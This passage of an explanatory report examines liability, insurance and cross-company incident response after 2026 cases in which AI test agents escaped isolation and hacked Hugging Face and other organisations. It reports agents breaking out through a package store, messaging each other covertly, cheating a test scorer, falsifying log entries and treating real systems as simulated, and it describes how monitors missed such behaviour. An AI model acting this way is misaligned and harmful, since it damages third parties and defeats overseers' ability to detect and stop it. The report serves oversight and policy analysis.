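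LASST was not hacked itself, but it claims a right to sue under the state's unfair competition law because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is not far-fetched. LASST is asking for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, not for money for Hugging Face. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

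OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Dickinson Wright, the company points to its published technical report, its slower pace of development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. All of these came after the hack. They may help persuade a judge that an order is unnecessary, but they don't show that OpenAI took enough care beforehand.

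The word "knowingly" may give OpenAI a better defence. AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI, but it doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew about the intrusion while it was happening. LASST would have to show that OpenAI's knowledge of what its models might do was enough to meet the "knowingly" requirement.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The original suit mainly concerned harm to ChatGPT's users and a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons. According to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), OpenAI responded that ChatGPT answered his questions but did not encourage him.

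On 28 September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face hack in asking for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. It would bar the company from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, or advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that rules should cover the whole industry. Tom's Hardware, in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, doubts that an order under Florida's trade practices law could control development in other states. OpenAI also tried to move the case to federal court, but the federal court sent it back to state court.

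California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the most direct challenge on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. This theory does not depend on what the agents intended, because it concerns what OpenAI's staff did and failed to do.

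Obtaining evidence is also a problem for the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the three suits.

### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. That law now mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

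According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either party.

The operator's test raises the question of whose recklessness counts. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and it is unclear whether software can do that. Hawley's description in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* is clearer, because it says users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. On that reading, a bank that gave its agent sensible permissions would not be liable even if the agent unexpectedly broke into another company. The developer's test is stricter, since "had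 reason to know" can cover a company that never thought about the risk but should have.

Two older proposals cover far more than hacking. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, developers would be liable for harm, including emotional distress, caused by a lack of reasonable care. The bill's text, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, also has sections on deployers and on "unconscionable" limits to liability.

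Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released the third proposal in March 2026 as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that the draft would let victims sue developers under both negligence and strict liability.

| Proposal | Developer | Deployer or operator | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
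| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking it had reason to expect | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for harm from a lack of reasonable care | Liable under a separate section with its own special rule | Introduced September 2025 |
| Blackburn's draft | Liable for negligence, defective products and broken warranties | Treated as a developer if it substantially modifies the product or deliberately misuses it | Draft released March 2026 |

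Blackburn's draft would also make a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm. Suppose a court finds the bank 60% at fault for a stranger's $1,000,000 loss and a start-up developer 40%, but the start-up has only $200,000. If each owed only its own share, the victim would get $800,000. Under joint and several liability, she would recover the full loss, and the bank would pay $800,000 instead of $600,000. The bank would have a strong reason to check the developer's finances and insurance before signing. The draft would void contract terms that waive the victim's rights or unreasonably limit liability.

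None of the three had become law by early December, and any bill still unpassed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats controlling both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees support for AI safety rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk.

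### Objections to liability

Opponents worry most about slowing development. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy penalties would hold American companies back in a race with China. A 2025 Hyperdimensional essay notes that the United States has shielded many new technologies from lawsuits, including vaccines, rocket launches and social media.

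Liability is meant to slow developers somewhat. If a company can run a risky test only because strangers bear the damage, making it pay will lead it to test more carefully or less often. But developers don't capture all the benefits of their work, so if they had to pay for every harm, they might abandon projects that were worth the risk. This is a reason to prefer a negligence standard for ordinary products. SC Media's *Humans are the real AI risk* proposes one under which vendors would be liable for known and foreseeable failures they chose not to address, since no model can resist every attack.

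RedState also objects that developers would pay for other people's crimes, and compares this to suing a carmaker because robbers escaped in its car. The comparison is fair if a criminal tells an agent to hack a hospital and gets around reasonable safeguards. It is a poor fit for the Hugging Face hack, because no outsider directed the agents and OpenAI was running them itself. SC Media notes that even carmakers are liable for predictable misuse that they ignored.

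The Hawley–Murphy bill is harder to apply to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards in an afternoon, so a court would have to decide whether such safeguards are reasonable. If they aren't, a developer might avoid liability only by not releasing a capable model at all. SC Media proposes putting more of the responsibility on whoever deploys the model, but that helps a victim only if the deployer can be found and can pay damages.

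The last objection is that hacking laws were written for people who meant to break in. Speakers at the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. That is a good reason for caution about prison sentences, but it matters less for compensation, because negligence does not require intent.

Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* explains why negligence would also be difficult to prove. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable even if it had hired and supervised the employee carefully. The law has no such rule for software, so Hugging Face would have to prove what reasonable care in testing a frontier model requires and that OpenAI fell short of it, even though OpenAI holds most of the evidence. OpenAI might also have acted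 reasonably in relaxing the model's safeguards, since the test was meant to find out what the model could do.

Weil would therefore hold frontier developers strictly liable, like the keepers of wild animals, who pay for the harm their animals do however careful they were. This suits a developer's internal tests, because one company chooses the model, the tools and the test, so it is clear who should pay. It suits the refund agent less well, because a developer, a vendor and a bank are all involved. Strict liability would bring back the problem that no way of splitting the loss gives each of them enough reason to act.

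### Insurance

A right to compensation is of little use if the company that owes it can't pay, so insurance matters. Insurers have begun to separate AI from their ordinary policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the policy-drafting company Verisk, to general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so two banks with otherwise similar policies may differ in whether they are covered for harm caused by generative AI.

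Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers certain claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The bank's 500 old complaints could support such a claim as well as a claim against the vendor. A fraud that would also have deceived the agent at the time of the assessment might not qualify, because the agent's performance would not have declined.

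Cyber insurance may not cover these losses. It usually covers break-ins, and a fraudster who obtains a refund with a convincing complaint hasn't broken into the bank's systems. Before launching the agent, the bank should ask its insurers in writing which policy would cover a false refund and which would cover a letter that gave a customer a false assurance.

Private insurance can't cover a catastrophe larger than any company's assets. The October panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, each nuclear operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator pays into a shared fund up to a fixed limit. A similar fund for frontier AI would make developers help pay for a careless rival's accident, which would give them a reason to want their rivals' tests inspected.

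## Monitoring and incident response across company boundaries

Liability and insurance deal with harm after it happens. Companies can limit the harm by noticing a misbehaving agent early and stopping it, but the signs are often spread across several companies. In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both developers published detailed accounts that show how long they took to notice the break-ins and why.

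Suppose the refund agent is trying to confirm a disputed card payment and starts guessing passwords at a card company. The card company sees the failed log-ins but may not know that an AI agent is behind them, let alone whose. The bank has the agent's instructions and records but may not know that anything is wrong. Catching and stopping the agent takes six steps.

| Step | Who has the information | What can get in the way |
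|---|---|---|
| Mark actions as an agent's | The company that gave the agent its account | Several agents share an account, or an agent uses a person's |
| Keep logs at each handover | Each company, for the part it handled | Privacy terms, trade secrets, short storage periods, fear of lawsuits |
| Alert someone who can act | Often the company under attack | It doesn't know whom to call |
| Stop the agent | Whoever runs it | Staff lack authority or don't take the alert seriously |
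| Tell those harmed | Whoever can trace where the agent went | Embarrassment, legal risk, uncertainty about what happened |
| Review the incident together | All of them | Each wants to protect its secrets and control what it publishes |

### From a test at OpenAI to Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. The models had no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available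 to customers, took part.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many AI agents taking a test had tasks they could not solve in the required way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack aimed at cheating on the test, mainly to learn how its automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

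Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

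On 5 July, after the store crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt store, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

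The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and the same storage account. The two companies compared this evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

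### The breaches in Anthropic's tests

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the connection open.

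In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The package registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, without having to identify the uploader.

The earliest of the three breaches dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and began telling the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR to review found a fourth breach, from January, which the first search had missed.

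In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, since a competitor's disclosure led to the discovery of the first three and preparations for an outside review led to the fourth. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

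### Cases without a customer

| Case | Who ran the agent | Who controlled the isolation | Who noticed first | Who could stop it | Time until the victim heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI had earlier alerts about its agents | OpenAI could halt the agents; Hugging Face could only shut them out | Already knew of the attack; learned its source after nine days |
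| Three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July | Anthropic, with Irregular | Irregular, in an environment it built for Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Irregular | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's January breach | Anthropic, with the same contractor | The same contractor | Anthropic | Anthropic or the contractor | At least six months |

In all of these cases, the developers deployed their own models, and the organisations they harmed had not bought the agents. The only known commercial relationship between attacker and victim was that OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face. A shared-responsibility table divides work between a supplier and its customer, so Hugging Face could not have used one to find out whose agents were in its systems or whom to call.

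An evaluation contractor doesn't fit these tables either. Irregular controlled the network, as an infrastructure provider would, but Anthropic wrote the instructions and could cut off the model. Either company could have found the open connection by trying to reach a website from inside the test environment. Anthropic has said it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to get repairs done, but it doesn't settle what the contractor was responsible for.

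Cases at Meta and Google also involved Irregular. A contractor that serves several developers can repeat a mistake in all their tests, but it can also correct it for all of them. Sometimes the tester runs the agent. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The institute ran the test and had deliberately given the model internet access, so a rule that covered only developers would not have applied to the institute.

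Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

1. Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for ways out of the test environment beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
3. Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks often look for another route.
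4. State in every prompt which systems and actions are allowed.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes outside the permitted scope.

Instructions that limit what a model may do should be orders, such as "do not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "you have no internet access". If the claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

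These practices give the tester most of the work, which makes sense because the tester controls the environment. But the developer should also check the isolation. Anthropic has paused and resumed outside tests, so it can refuse access to a tester that has not completed the checks.

### Identity and logs

Staff can trace an agent's actions more easily if the agent has its own account. OpenAI had given many research agents the same credential for the package store, and the agents used it to leave one another messages. With separate credentials, staff could more easily have identified the agents involved on 27 June and cut off only those. The Cloud Security Alliance survey described earlier found that such credential sharing is common.

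Separate accounts for agents are less help to the company whose systems an agent enters. The agents entered Hugging Face with users' log-ins that were already exposed on the internet, so any label identifying them as OpenAI's would have been lost. A label helps when an agent strays while using its own account, as the refund agent might, but not when it uses someone else's. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore recommends short-lived credentials, minimal permissions and watching for accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human".

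Logs are only useful if the agent can't change them. Wijk and colleagues reviewed transcripts and found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. All the examples were small experiments, and the false entries targeted the test's scorer rather than people. But a more careful forgery would be harder to find. A log kept by a second company provides a check, as an independent custodian's statements do for an investor.

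The available records don't fully match. In Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, agents ran a command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed full control of a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, at 11:34. If this was the same machine, the two accounts differ by more than seven hours.

Modal had part of the evidence too. Its customer had left the machine open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the company's platform and isolation had held (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under the usual division of cloud responsibilities, Modal had met its obligations, because customers control access to what they build. But nobody was responsible for connecting events at Modal, Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had also used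 accounts on four other services during the incident, so the evidence was spread across still more companies.

A supplier's safeguards can also slow an investigation. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse and first tried commercial providers' AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. A company would do better to arrange such access before an attack.

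### Plans for stopping an agent

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes emergency plans based on a four-stage process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act and recover. A developer could block particular users, limit how often they used a model, remove some of its abilities, forbid certain uses or shut it down. The developer would decide in advance what should trigger each measure and who had the authority to take it.

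O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer raises its limit on hourly use, and political groups use the model's agents to destabilise a small country. After journalists expose the campaign, the developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, warns the other customers and informs the authorities. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to allow such restrictions and customers to have a fallback ready.

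They also treated computing power as a point of oversight, which brings in cloud companies. A playbook shared with a cloud company could list which customers must stay online and which machines run each model, so that the company could stop one model without stopping the others.

The proposal covered models that customers already used through a service the developer controlled, and it excluded open-weight models. The 2026 breaches happened during tests in which developers had deliberately removed the safeguards they use for customers, so a plan that began at release would have started too late.

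OpenAI's new plan covers training and testing as well. If its monitors detect a severe violation, they page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

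It is less clear that the 30-minute rule would have helped on 27 June. Staff quickly found that a test was causing the suspicious activity, so they might have treated the alert as a false alarm. The rule needs to state that knowing which agent broke a boundary is not a reason to let it continue. OpenAI is now writing severity levels that cover unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to get around boundaries.

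Shutting down a model also requires a complete list of what is running. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they later found another version and stopped it on 29 July. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Six days after it cut off access, agents in other tests were taking control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

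Anthropic has added a live monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's trials on the recorded incidents, live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This miss is a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

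Both developers' published plans deal mainly with their own systems and testers. OpenAI's plan assigns decisions about notifying affected parties, but a company that detects an outside agent also needs a contact at the developer who can halt it. A shared emergency contact list would be easy to add. It would have helped Hugging Face only after its investigators recognised OpenAI's machine name, which is another reason to exchange technical evidence early.

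### Telling those affected

Once the developers understood what had happened, they told most victims quickly. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began notifying organisations three days after identifying the first three breaches. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody had connected the evidence or looked for it.

The unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal took place in June. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not hear until 10 September, at least ten days later and possibly as many as 40.

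A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened the wait in Australia but would have done little for Hugging Face. The deadlines in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are for reports to public authorities, so the victim would still depend on someone passing on the news.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. SB 53's definition is narrow and might leave out a break-in that hurts nobody. It is unclear whether stolen credentials and copied code would count as serious damage to property under the EU's AI Act. NIS2 can require the company under attack to report, but that company often knows the least about the agent.

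A reporting rule based on harm also excludes near misses. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal system but not that they would attack Hugging Face six days later. A duty to report any serious escape from isolation would have applied on 5 July. It would produce more reports, many about events that caused no harm, so regulators would need a brief form for minor cases.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that tracks AI hazards as well as incidents. Early labels in its entries can mislead. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Anthropic's later assessment also attributes them to recklessness and biased reasoning by the models. A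 regulator who relied on the entry might ask only for better configuration.

### Too many records for people to read

Critics can object, with reason, that no company has enough staff to review what its agents do. After finding the January breach, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take a person about eight million hours at one a minute. Difficult transcripts would take far longer than a minute each, since the runs that led to the four breaches lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

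Anthropic therefore used software to look for signs of internet access, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. People still had to decide what the incidents meant and whom to tell.

Automated review can fail as well. Anthropic's first search, which also relied on AI, had missed the January breach. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the OpenAI transcripts and found that it made errors and often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was reviewing. A company can reduce these risks by using a different model for the review, testing whether it finds known incidents, and having people check a random sample of what it clears.

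At OpenAI, though, people saw some of the important alerts. They investigated on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests continued or soon resumed. A fixed rule for when to stop might have corrected those decisions, but reading more transcripts would not have. Such a rule also does not require extra staff to read every log.

The refund agent needs much less review. With the ledger and platform checks described earlier, a clerk would review only the exceptions, so nobody would have to read 2,000 ordinary complaints a week.

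Many deployers are not yet ready for even this. In the survey cited earlier, 84% claimed visibility but only 49% could audit every action. Help Net Security reports that 70% of respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year ago. Only a quarter said that explicitly defining what an agent may do was one of their two main controls. The article does not name the survey's sponsor, but it quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells security software and would benefit if more firms restricted their agents' access.

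### Reviewing an incident together

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for six days. They took no payment and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested it had not redacted. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation from the review. The researchers could not run the model that did most of the damage. The public has only OpenAI's own account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

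Anthropic has agreed to a broader review by METR. It will last eight weeks at first, cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allow employees to share confidential information. The Decoder reports that, for a thorough investigation, METR would also like outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Anthropic's own experience shows why access to the models matters. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions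 and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which nobody could have learned from the transcript alone.

Victims' records can also help establish what happened. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack, but the two companies published separate reports, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before its publication. A joint review with access to logs from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal could establish whether the agents had full control of the outside machine at 04:01 or only at 11:34.
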